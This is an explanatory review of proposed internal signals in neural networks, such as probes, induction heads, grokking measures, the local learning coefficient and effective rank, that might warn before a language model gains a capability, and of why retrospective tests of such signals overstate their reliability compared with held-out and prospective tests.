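# Retrospective and prospective tests of internal signals that an AI model is about to gain a capability

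## What counts as an internal signal, and what makes a test prospective

An internal signal is a quantity that researchers compute from a neural network's weights, its activations as it processes an input, or the gradients that update it during training. A behavioural evaluation, by contrast, scores the network's answers. In small models, researchers have found several internal signals that change before a new ability shows in the answers. If the same held for the largest models, a developer could learn that an ability was coming in time to prepare for it. How far to trust such a signal depends partly on the network and partly on what the researchers already knew when they chose the signal.

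### Training, checkpoints and scores

A language model begins as an enormous formula full of random numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. The training algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. Together, these directions form the gradient, and one round of shifts is a training step. Programmers write the algorithm but not the facts or skills the model learns. In a primer on emergence, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that people can therefore find out what a model can do only by testing it.

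Developers usually measure progress by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text the model has not seen. For a single token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is about 0.69 if the probability was one half and about 0.11 if it was nine tenths. Loss is calculated from the model's outputs, so it is not an internal signal. Because developers already track loss, an internal signal adds value as a warning only if it gives earlier or more reliable warning than the loss curve.

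During training, developers periodically save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can later test like a finished model. A behavioural evaluation might give each checkpoint 500 three-digit addition problems and count the correct answers. If the pass mark is 50%, the first checkpoint to reach it marks the emergence event. A signal that changes earlier is a precursor, and the lead time is the gap between that change and the event, measured in steps, tokens or days.

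### A probe read at successive checkpoints

The easiest internal signal to picture is a linear probe. For example, a researcher freezes a checkpoint, runs a few thousand addition problems through it, and records the activations at one layer, which are a long list of numbers for each problem. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the right answer from a weighted sum of those numbers and scores it on problems not used in training. Repeating this at later checkpoints gives a curve that shows whether the information needed for the answer is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. As *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out, whether the network uses that information is a separate question.

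The probe's curve sometimes rises first. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained a probe on each of eight tasks at every checkpoint. On all eight, at every model size, the probe could extract the correct output at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. But the probe is itself a trained classifier, so some of its success may come from its own training rather than from the model.

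The model may also never catch up with the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models released with their checkpoints, and found that probe accuracy rose over pretraining at several sizes. But in one of the models, the number of trials on which the probe was right and the model was wrong also rose, from 75 to 225. Used as a warning that the model was about to gain a capability, that probe would have flagged answers the model kept getting wrong.

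A probe can also become accurate too early to be a useful warning. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports probes for 164 concepts with a median accuracy of 65% on an untrained network and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, which left almost no room for later improvement. Such a signal changes before every ability that appears after that checkpoint, so it doesn't warn of any particular one. High accuracy also doesn't establish what kind of structure the network contains. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a probe can succeed on almost any smooth target if the network has a wide enough set of nonlinear features, and it can miss features that are present if the network packs many of them into the same few dimensions.

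### Emergence in time and emergence in size

The word "emergence" has two uses in this field. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which is a comparison between finished models. The word is also used for an ability that appears in a single model during training. The two uses are easy to confuse because both produce a graph that is flat and then steep.

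Only a comparison of checkpoints from a single training run can give a warning in the ordinary sense. A model with 6.7 billion parameters is not an earlier state of one with 175 billion, so nothing in the smaller model happens "before" anything in the larger one. Comparisons across model sizes also have few data points. The GPT-3 family, which much of the early argument relied on, had four publicly available sizes as of March 2023. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, and a jump somewhere in that gap is hard to tell from a steep but steady climb. Within a training run, the developer can save as many checkpoints as it wants.

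Some of the sudden jumps come from how the task is scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this with simple algebra. Suppose a model's probability *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly with scale. If the task needs *L* tokens in a row and the metric accepts only a perfect answer, the score is roughly *p* to the power *L* (treating the tokens as independent, which is not quite true). With five tokens, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

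Schaeffer and his co-authors then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, and the jumps smoothed out. When they kept the strict metric but used many more test questions, the small models scored slightly above chance rather than zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

The argument covers many cases but probably not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes, and objects that part of the BIG-Bench analysis set a very high bar for counting anything as emergent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, points to sharp transitions within single training runs that also appear in continuous metrics. CSET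 adds that people devised the smooth metrics after seeing the jumps, and that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't.

The artefact makes it easy to give early warning of a pass on an all-or-nothing test. With five tokens and a pass mark of 50%, the emergence event occurs only when *p* reaches about 0.87. Any quantity that tracks *p* and triggers an alarm at 0.7 will therefore lead the event, whether it comes from inside the model or from a scoring method that gives partial credit for the same answers. An internal signal should therefore be compared with the smoothest behavioural score available.

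Researchers hoped to foresee such jumps before this dispute began. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) asked for tools to inspect models and "better foresee unexpected jumps in capabilities". They also proposed trying to predict a model's capabilities "given only its weights", including latent abilities that standard prompts do not bring out.

### Three grades of test

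A test is retrospective if the team knew the outcome when it chose how to run the test. For example, a team might have the probe curves from five finished runs and know when the ability appeared in each. It tries several layers and alarm thresholds, then picks the combination that gives the longest lead time. If the team then fixes that layer and threshold and applies them to runs it didn't use to choose them, the test is held-out, even if those runs finished years ago. In a prospective test, the team records the signal, the threshold, the event it is predicting and the scoring method before the outcome exists.

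| | Retrospective | Held-out | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and alarm threshold | Open until the team has seen the outcomes | Fixed before scoring | Fixed on record |
| Emergence event and scoring | Open | Fixed before scoring | Fixed on record |
| Outcome of the scored runs | Known | Already exists, or could be known | Does not exist yet |
| Main remaining danger | Luck and tuning | Leaks, or a quiet choice among several rules | Too few runs to tell skill from luck |

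Barez and colleagues judge that most of the existing evidence is retrospective. That evidence is still useful, because people find candidate signals by looking back, and someone has to find a candidate before anyone can test it. But a retrospective search produces candidates whether or not there is a real signal to find.

Suppose the team tries 200 signals on its five runs, and none of them has anything to do with the ability. In any given run, each signal is as likely to move before the event as after it. The chance that a particular signal moves first in all five runs is then one half to the fifth power, or 1 in 32. The team should therefore expect about 6 of the 200 signals to have a perfect record. The chance of finding none is around 0.2%, so the team is nearly certain to have at least one signal to publish that, shown alone, appears to have predicted the event in all five runs.

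If we then freeze those six signals and train five new runs, each signal again has a 1 in 32 chance of passing by chance. On average about 0.2 signals would pass, so usually none would. If one of the original 200 were a real precursor, it would be one of about seven signals left after the first round, with no way to tell it from the others. After the second round, it would most likely be the only one left.

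If the team had searched all ten runs at the start, the expected number of signals leading in every run by luck would still be about 0.2, since 200/1,024 is about 0.2. Testing on new runs helps because only the six signals already named can pass. When searching finished runs, a team that finds nothing can keep adding candidates. It can try ten alarm thresholds for each signal, then five ways of smoothing the curve, which turns 200 candidates into 10,000. If each variant behaves like a coin flip, about ten of them will lead in all ten runs by luck. A reader of the published result sees one signal with a record of ten out of ten and can't tell how many others the team tried.

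### Runs in which nothing happens

The coin-toss assumption is optimistic, because a quantity that drifts steadily upward in every run will cross a low threshold early each time, and so will precede the event in the fresh runs just as it did in the old ones. To show that this signal is uninformative, the team needs runs in which the ability never appears, where any alarm is a false alarm. Researchers can produce such runs deliberately by setting up the training so that the ability cannot form (a blocked run).

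Ecologists reached this point earlier, while looking for statistical signs that a lake or a fish stock is about to collapse. The title of Boettiger and Hastings (2012), *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, refers to a California conviction that rested on testimony that a random person had less than 1 chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description. The state's Supreme Court threw the conviction out in 1968, because the chance that an innocent person matches is different from the chance that a matching person is innocent. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations under constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching, and picked out the 266 that died out by chance. Before the collapse, many of these showed the two standard warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (each value resembling the one before it). This happens because a population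 that dies out by bad luck must take a string of steps in the same direction, which looks like a trend. Anyone who had studied only the collapsed populations would have concluded that the signs predict collapse. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replication, with every replicate counted, including those in which nothing happened.

Studying only the neural networks that gained an ability can make a warning signal look more reliable than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs gain an ability, and the signal appears in all 10 but also in 30 of the other 90. A study of those 10 would find the signal every time, but a developer who saw it in one of the 100 runs should expect the ability only one time in four. The 30 false alarms may not be due to chance. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show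 the standard warning signs and never undergo a transition.

A warning sign may be of little use even when the theory behind it is sound. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied honey bee colonies, which according to the standard models should show warning signs before they collapse. The expected trends appeared in the hives' temperature records, but they barely separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature separated them slightly better, though still not well. For neural networks, the comparable simple measure is pretraining loss.

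### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued for nearly two centuries over whether it matters that a prediction is made before the result is known. Dellsén, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025), says a hypothesis accommodates data if somebody designed it to fit them, and predicts them if it fits without such design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck, while Mill thought such successes fit to impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill. He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some independent reason behind it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis regardless of when it was proposed.

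Many philosophers now hold a middle position, that prediction matters only as a sign of something else that is good. In Patrick Maher's example, a person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses. We would trust that person's prediction of the hundredth toss, but not the prediction of someone who had watched the 99 tosses and recited the results, although the two lists are identical. Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) that the danger in accommodation is overfitting, which means fitting the noise along with the pattern, and that accommodation is defective only when nothing guards against this. By this standard, old training runs could provide real support for a signal that follows from a theory with nothing tuned, but not for one found by the 200-signal search.

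The same reasoning also supports held-out tests. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but it still counts as a success for general relativity because he seems not to have built the theory around it. A finished run can serve in the same way if the team never consulted it. However, outsiders have to take the team's word for that, whereas they can check a forecast that was recorded in advance.

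Prospective testing brings a different temptation, though. Dellsén points out that a scientist who has committed to a hypothesis has a motive to distort the data that come in afterwards, while one who fits a hypothesis to existing data has much less of one. A developer has the same motive if it has publicly forecast an emergence event and also runs and marks the evaluation that decides whether the event happened.

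## Signals found after the fact in small models

Most of the known internal signals were found in small models that had already finished training. The researchers usually wanted to explain an ability they had already seen appear, so they could use results from the end of training, which a forecaster wouldn't have. For each signal, it therefore matters how much finding it depended on knowing how training ended, and whether the loss curve changed just as early.

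### Induction heads

Most of these models are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in a text and updates the lists layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from every earlier position, then copies mostly from the positions whose keys match the query.

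Two attention heads in different layers can together continue a repeated pattern. In the sequence A B C A B ?, each letter stands for any token. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies the previous token's identity into each position, so the position holding C also carries the information that B came before it. In the later layer, the induction head forms a query at the final B that matches positions preceded by B. Only the position holding C matches, so the head copies C and raises its probability as the next token. The rule doesn't depend on what A, B and C are, so it works even on strings of random tokens.

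Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They linked the heads to in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Their internal signal was the prefix-matching score, the share of a head's attention that falls on the token an induction head should pick when the model is given a repeated string of random tokens.

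Both quantities jumped in the same window, about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training (about 1 to 3 billion in the small models). The in-context score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then hardly changed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as it does early on.

These results don't show that the induction head forms before the ability appears, though. Both emerged in the same window of training, which the team had defined using the ability's own score. A short lead would also have been hard to detect in the larger models. The team saved those models each time the step count doubled, and the window, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, spans one doubling, so it contains only about one checkpoint per model. The training loss also had a visible bump in the window, so anyone watching it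 would have noticed a change at the same time.

The evidence that the heads cause the ability is stronger. A one-layer transformer can't build a circuit that needs two layers, and the ordinary one-layer models gained little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key at position *j* becomes a blend of the key at that position and the key before it:

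*k*ⱼ ← σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training sets the number α separately for each head, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head. With it, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. Deleting the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. The team did not test deletions in its full-scale models, and it warned that a broader change might have caused both events, such as the models first learning to combine heads across layers.

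An earlier signal does appear in the previous-token head. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Its previous-token heads began to form in a stage that ran from step 6,500 to step 8,500, and induction heads and in-context learning followed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The first stage therefore began about 2,000 steps before the second. This order makes sense because an induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head has done its copying. Even before step 6,500, the heads that would later make up the circuit had begun to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal state. But the researchers could identify those heads only because they knew which ones would end up in the circuit.

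The previous-token head later became the basis for forecasts fixed in advance. But a monitor that tracks this head could miss a model that learns induction by another route. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of such a route in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this route, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position number, and the induction head then attends to the position right after it. A model that learned induction this way might never form a previous-token head.

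The timing also varies with the set-up. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that, in a minimal version of the task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length (the amount of text the model processes at once). Doubling the context would make the wait about four times as long, so a lead time measured in training steps on one model is a poor guide to the lead time on another.

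### Hidden progress on parity and modular addition

On some tasks, the loss barely falls until near the end of training. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied one such task, sparse parity, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Each input is a string of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a fixed set of *k* of them. The network isn't told which *k* matter. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a network that has found two of the three correct values still does no better than chance.

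Many kinds of network solved small versions of the problem within 100,000 steps, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons and some single neurons. In almost all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues ran the training a million times to test whether it was searching at random until it found the answer. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of the million runs did.

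The team's explanation is based on the gradient. In the simplest case, a single neuron that starts with equal weights, the gradient for each input value is a correlation. It involves *k* − 1 values if the input matters and *k* + 1 if it doesn't. The correlation over fewer values is larger, so each training step pushes the relevant weights slightly harder than the rest. The team calls this difference the Fourier gap. It is far too small for one step to visibly change the error, but its effect adds up over thousands of steps.

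The signal suggested by the theory was the largest distance that any one weight had moved since the start of training. This distance rose gradually while the loss and the error stayed flat. The team also plotted it for networks trained on noise, where there was nothing to learn, and it looked different in those runs. The noise runs are an early example of blocked runs. The signal also came from a theory rather than a search, which counts in its favour.

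For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at 49% or above for nearly all the time before success, and that this share of the time approaches 100% as *n* grows. An accuracy test therefore gives almost no warning on such a task, while an internal signal could in principle give warning for most of the run. They also found that runs with the same starting weights but different training data finished at similar times. The starting weights therefore held much of the information about when the ability would arrive, although nobody had a way to extract it.

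Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a similar build-up, but they had to work backwards from the finished network to see it. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

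The team analyzed the trained network and found that it adds by rotation. It converts the number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number called a frequency, and does the same for *b*. It then combines the two using the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, and gives every candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is the right answer. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves reinforce one another only at the right answer.

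Two signals follow from this. For restricted loss, the team deleted everything from the network's outputs except the waves at those five frequencies and measured the loss of what remained. For excluded loss, it deleted only the five and measured the loss on the training pairs, which rises as the network comes to rely on rotation in place of memory. (Both calculations edit the outputs, so they sit at the border of what counts as an internal signal. The inside knowledge lies in the choice of frequencies.)

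Excluded loss began to rise at about epoch 1,400, and the loss on unseen pairs didn't drop until about epoch 9,400. That 8,000-epoch lead is long for a process that was over by epoch 14,000, but it depends heavily on hindsight. The researchers identified the five frequencies from the finished network and then went back to the earlier checkpoints. Because 113 is prime, any of the 56 distinct frequencies would work equally well, and nothing in the task marks out these five, so someone watching a new run would not know which frequencies to use.

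The measures that don't need the list of frequencies were less useful. One of them, which tracks how much a few frequencies dominate the weights, rose sharply only in the last phase, when the loss on unseen pairs was already falling. The sum of the squared weights started to fall early, but training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and would tend to lower the sum even if no circuit were forming. Nanda and colleagues write that they lack a theory that would let them "predict *when* the phase transition will happen ex ante".

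A small change of task can require a different signal. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that one Fourier measure tracks progress well on modular addition and another on modular multiplication. Moving to a language model is a much larger change. Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments differ from pretraining in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over.

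### Grammar and factual recall

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for a precursor in a model trained on ordinary text. They trained BERT-Base, a model of about 110 million parameters that learns by filling in hidden words, from three random starting points. Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammatical links. One might attend from a verb to its object, and another from a noun to its adjective. To measure this syntactic attention structure, the team took the best head for each type of link and scored how often it picked out the right word in 1,000 newspaper documents.

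The attention score rose sharply within a brief window of training, and soon afterwards the model started to do well on BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. Both changes happened during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, so the score led the improvement on BLiMP by at most about 10,000 steps. As with induction heads, the loss began to fall at the same time as the internal signal changed. The attention score still added information, because a fall in average loss doesn't indicate that the model is about to learn grammar.

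The team dated each change to the moment of greatest acceleration. For a curve *f*, that is the step *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)].

Finding the maximum requires the whole curve, and the value at any single step depends on a measurement taken Δ steps later. The paper's worked example uses a Δ of 5,000 steps, so an observer who used that interval during training would use up at least half of the lead confirming that the signal had moved.

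Chen and colleagues then tested whether grammatical ability depends on the structure. They added a term to the training loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words. When the penalty applied throughout training, the structure didn't form and the more complex grammatical abilities never emerged. Applying it for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model, apparently because the structure competes with another useful strategy that a model can learn early. Across ordinary runs with different random seeds, the attention score didn't correlate with ability, so a higher score in this model doesn't mean that more ability will follow.

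Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that the loss stayed flat while internal structure formed. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned which answers are common overall. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the best level achievable from those overall frequencies alone. Finally, it began to learn each person's attributes.

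Earlier work on fully trained models had described how a transformer recalls such facts. Attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, later layers look up what the model has stored about the person, and a final attention step retrieves the requested attribute. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that this last step was forming during the plateau. Until that step exists, most of the correction from a wrong answer goes to tokens other than the name, so the model learns about individuals very slowly. As they expected, attention to the name tokens rose throughout the plateau.

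To test the idea, the researchers saved checkpoints from one run, started a second run from scratch, and replaced the second model's attention patterns with those from a checkpoint of the first. The new model learned faster when the checkpoint came from later in the plateau, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau. However, patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because at that stage the model attends to the type of attribute and gives little attention to the name. An alarm set to go off at the first change in attention would therefore go off while the patterns were becoming less useful for learning.

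The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. So the possible lead time depends on the training data, and a developer would need to know something about how the relevant facts are distributed before using a rise in attention to predict when the capability will appear.

### The local learning coefficient

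Unlike the signals described so far, the local learning coefficient doesn't require someone to know what to look for. Hoogland and colleagues tracked it in their 3-million-parameter model. It measures how much room there is to change the weights slightly without making the loss much worse.

Suppose the weights sit at the bottom of a dip in the loss. Consider all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is no more than ε above the bottom, and call the volume of that region *V*(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as

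*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1),

where *c* and *m* are constants for that dip (in simple cases *m* is 1 and the logarithm drops out). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With two weights and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just *w*₁², the second weight has no effect. The region is then a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ is ½. A lower coefficient means more freedom to move the weights harmlessly, which mathematicians describe as a more degenerate landscape. It is also possible to read the coefficient as a measure of how complex the model is.

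Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues estimated it by starting from a checkpoint and moving the weights at random, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards the checkpoint. They then multiplied the average rise in loss by a fixed factor. The estimate is low when the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which a half-trained network hasn't reached. The team used the estimator on such networks anyway and found it stable as long as the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough.

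They drew a boundary wherever the coefficient's curve levelled off, then looked for what had changed in the model between one boundary and the next.

| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and the coefficient fell |
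| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning appeared |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

Training runs from other random seeds divided into similar stages. A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input, and the method divided its training into stages too. In two late stages, the coefficient fell sharply while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. The theory behind the coefficient mainly describes rises, and the team calls a full explanation of the falls an open problem.

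The coefficient has obvious weaknesses. The researchers smoothed the curve from the finished run before looking for flat spots, but an observer watching a run can't tell whether a flat curve has paused or ended until it moves again. The stages also coincide with the changes in ability rather than precede them, and in a later comparison of many signals the coefficient did not lead. Despite the word "drives" in its title, the paper leaves the causal link to future work. Barez and colleagues describe a refined version that follows individual heads and doesn't require researchers to specify the type of head in advance. It takes a lot of computation, and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on toy models.

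### What hindsight can establish

In their survey, Barez and colleagues class "nearly all demonstrations" that internal changes lead to behavioural ones as retrospective, because researchers typically analyse the mechanism after training, derive a signal from it, and then apply that signal to the saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues take syntactic attention and the recall circuits as evidence that lead time can exist, but they don't consider any such signal reliable until someone has tested it prospectively.

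The amount of hindsight behind these signals varies a good deal. The parity signal came from a theory of the gradient, and the recall signal came from earlier work on other models, so researchers could have used either in a forecast with little change. The grokking measures depend on five numbers that can only be obtained from the finished network, so researchers could not have used them to forecast.

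Internal signals also don't consistently improve on the loss curve. In the parity, modular addition and biography experiments, the signal moved while the loss was flat, but researchers had built all three tasks, and each contains essentially one thing to learn. In the two cases where models trained on ordinary text changed abruptly inside (induction heads and syntactic attention), the loss curve bent at the same time. Real text contains so many things to learn that most individual abilities would barely affect the average loss. An internal signal might well be better than the loss at detecting those abilities, but these experiments don't test that.

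The causal results are the most solid part of this work because they come from experiments that changed the training. But a cause of a capability isn't necessarily a reliable warning that the capability is about to appear. Chen and colleagues showed that grammatical ability doesn't develop without syntactic attention. A signal based on a necessary structure like this should miss few events, but it can raise false alarms because the structure may form long before the ability does, or in a model that never gains it. Zucchet and colleagues came closer to showing that a structure is sufficient, since models given the finished attention patterns started learning facts without a plateau. A signal based on a sufficient structure should raise few false alarms, but it can miss a model that gains the ability in another way.

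A necessary precursor to a dangerous ability may be most useful to developers while it is still absent, because its absence is a reason to think the ability isn't close. That reason is weaker if a model can develop the same ability in another way, and GPT-2's version of the induction head suggests that this is possible.

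## Comparing many signals across saved checkpoints

The studies described so far each tracked one or two signals for a particular ability. Other studies choose a set of measurements, compute them at every saved checkpoint, and see which changes first across many tasks. This makes it harder to report only the signal that happened to work. Researchers still have to define "changes first", and in one of these studies the result depends heavily on the definition.

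### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a model's activations mainly vary in. Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 addition problems and records the 128 activations in its last layer for each one. The result is 200 points in a 128-dimensional space, but the points may lie close to a line or a plane, and so vary mainly in one or two dimensions.

A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, gives numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on that measure how far the points extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares that add up to 1:

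*p*ᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

The effective rank is 4 if four directions have equal shares, but about 1.2 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured effective rank on ordinary web text through the training of Pythia and OLMo-2, another open family with public checkpoints. Effective rank went through a collapse, an expansion and a later compression in models of different sizes. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a similar drop, recovery and late decline for a related quantity in Pythia-1.4B. Both papers describe finished runs, and neither sets an alarm rule. A number computed on general text also can't indicate which ability is coming.

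Effective rank also varies between finished models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares 108 small models trained with different amounts of data and different settings. It finds that the effective rank of the matrix that turns a model's final activations into token scores is "predictive but not deterministic" of performance.

### Five measures on eight tasks

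Jayadev Billa, an independent researcher, asked whether the collapse and recovery come before new abilities. The first version of *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, from February 2026, covered five models with 405,000 to 85 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at once, from copying digits to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. That gives 120 possible emergence events. An emergence event is the first step at which accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. A model that is slow to learn easy multiplication is also slow to learn hard multiplication, so the number of independent observations is closer to 40.

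Billa computed effective rank separately for each task and compared it with the local learning coefficient, the sharpest curvature of the loss, and two measures of how varied the gradients are. To decide whether a measure changed before accuracy did, the February version used cross-correlation, which slides one curve along another in time and finds the shift at which they match best. If a measure's curve has to move later to line up with the accuracy curve, the measure counts as a precursor. The test requires the whole accuracy curve, so nobody could run it until the ability had appeared.

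Effective rank led in 75% to 100% of the hard cases across the four smaller model sizes, the only ones with reported rates. The local learning coefficient led in none of 24, though Billa computed it only in the smallest model. Counting only hard cases affects these results. An appendix lists 13 candidate warning signs derived from the measures, such as the depth of the collapse and the speed of the recovery, and none of them preceded the event more than 69% of the time across all model sizes.

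The depth of the collapse correlated with the order in which a model learned the tasks, at 0.57 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all of that correlation came from the gap between easy and hard tasks. Within a difficulty class, the ordering was right only 27% of the time. Someone could use the signal to predict that a model would learn multiplication after copying, which is easy to guess without it, but not whether the model would learn multiplication before modular arithmetic.

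A later version of the paper adds a sixth model, with 151 million parameters, and uses a simpler rule, which counts effective rank as a precursor if it reaches its lowest point before the ability appears. By this rule, effective rank was a precursor in all 18 hard cases (three tasks at six model sizes).

That perfect score was almost guaranteed. The collapse happens in the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task in every model, and the hard tasks are those that take thousands of steps to learn. In these 18 cases, the earliest any ability appeared was step 2,600. An alarm that went off at step 1,000 of every run, without measuring anything, would have got the same score.

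Effective rank also does poorly against a smoother behavioural score. Billa recorded the log-probability that each model assigned to the right answer, which starts to rise well before accuracy does. The table gives the share of hard cases in which effective rank reached its lowest point before the log-probability had completed a given fraction of its total rise. The last column instead gives the share in which effective rank reached its lowest point before accuracy reached 50%.

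| Model size | A quarter of the rise | Half | Three quarters | 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 89% |

In the three larger models, the log-probability had usually completed half its rise before effective rank reached its lowest point. Billa discounts this halfway mark because accuracy there is typically no more than 15%, so the model can't yet do the task. That is a good reason not to treat it as the emergence event, but it can still serve as a warning, since a warning should come before the model can do the task. In these models, the log-probability, which is measured from the outputs, usually gave the earlier warning.

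The results on Pythia are weaker still. The general collapse and recovery reappeared, but the task-level signals in the February version did not. In the later version, seven standard benchmarks again showed no precursor. Billa attributes this to the benchmarks being too easy for models of that size. Billa then screened seven more benchmarks and found one that Pythia-2.8B learns late, a set of object-ordering puzzles. The model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training.

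Effective rank on these puzzles hit its lowest point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, so the paper reports a lead of about 49,000 steps. However, effective rank also collapsed at step 32 in Pythia-410M, which never scored above 28% on the puzzles and later fell to 4%. The signal would have been a false alarm for that model.

This evidence is retrospective, because Billa didn't fix an alarm rule on some runs and then test it on others. Training with three random seeds gave the same ordering each time, as expected from a collapse that always comes so early. An attempt to show that the collapse has a causal role was also inconclusive. Freezing the input layer for the first 1,000 steps made the smallest model learn addition 8,000 steps sooner with one seed but later than usual with another.

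### The order in which abilities appear

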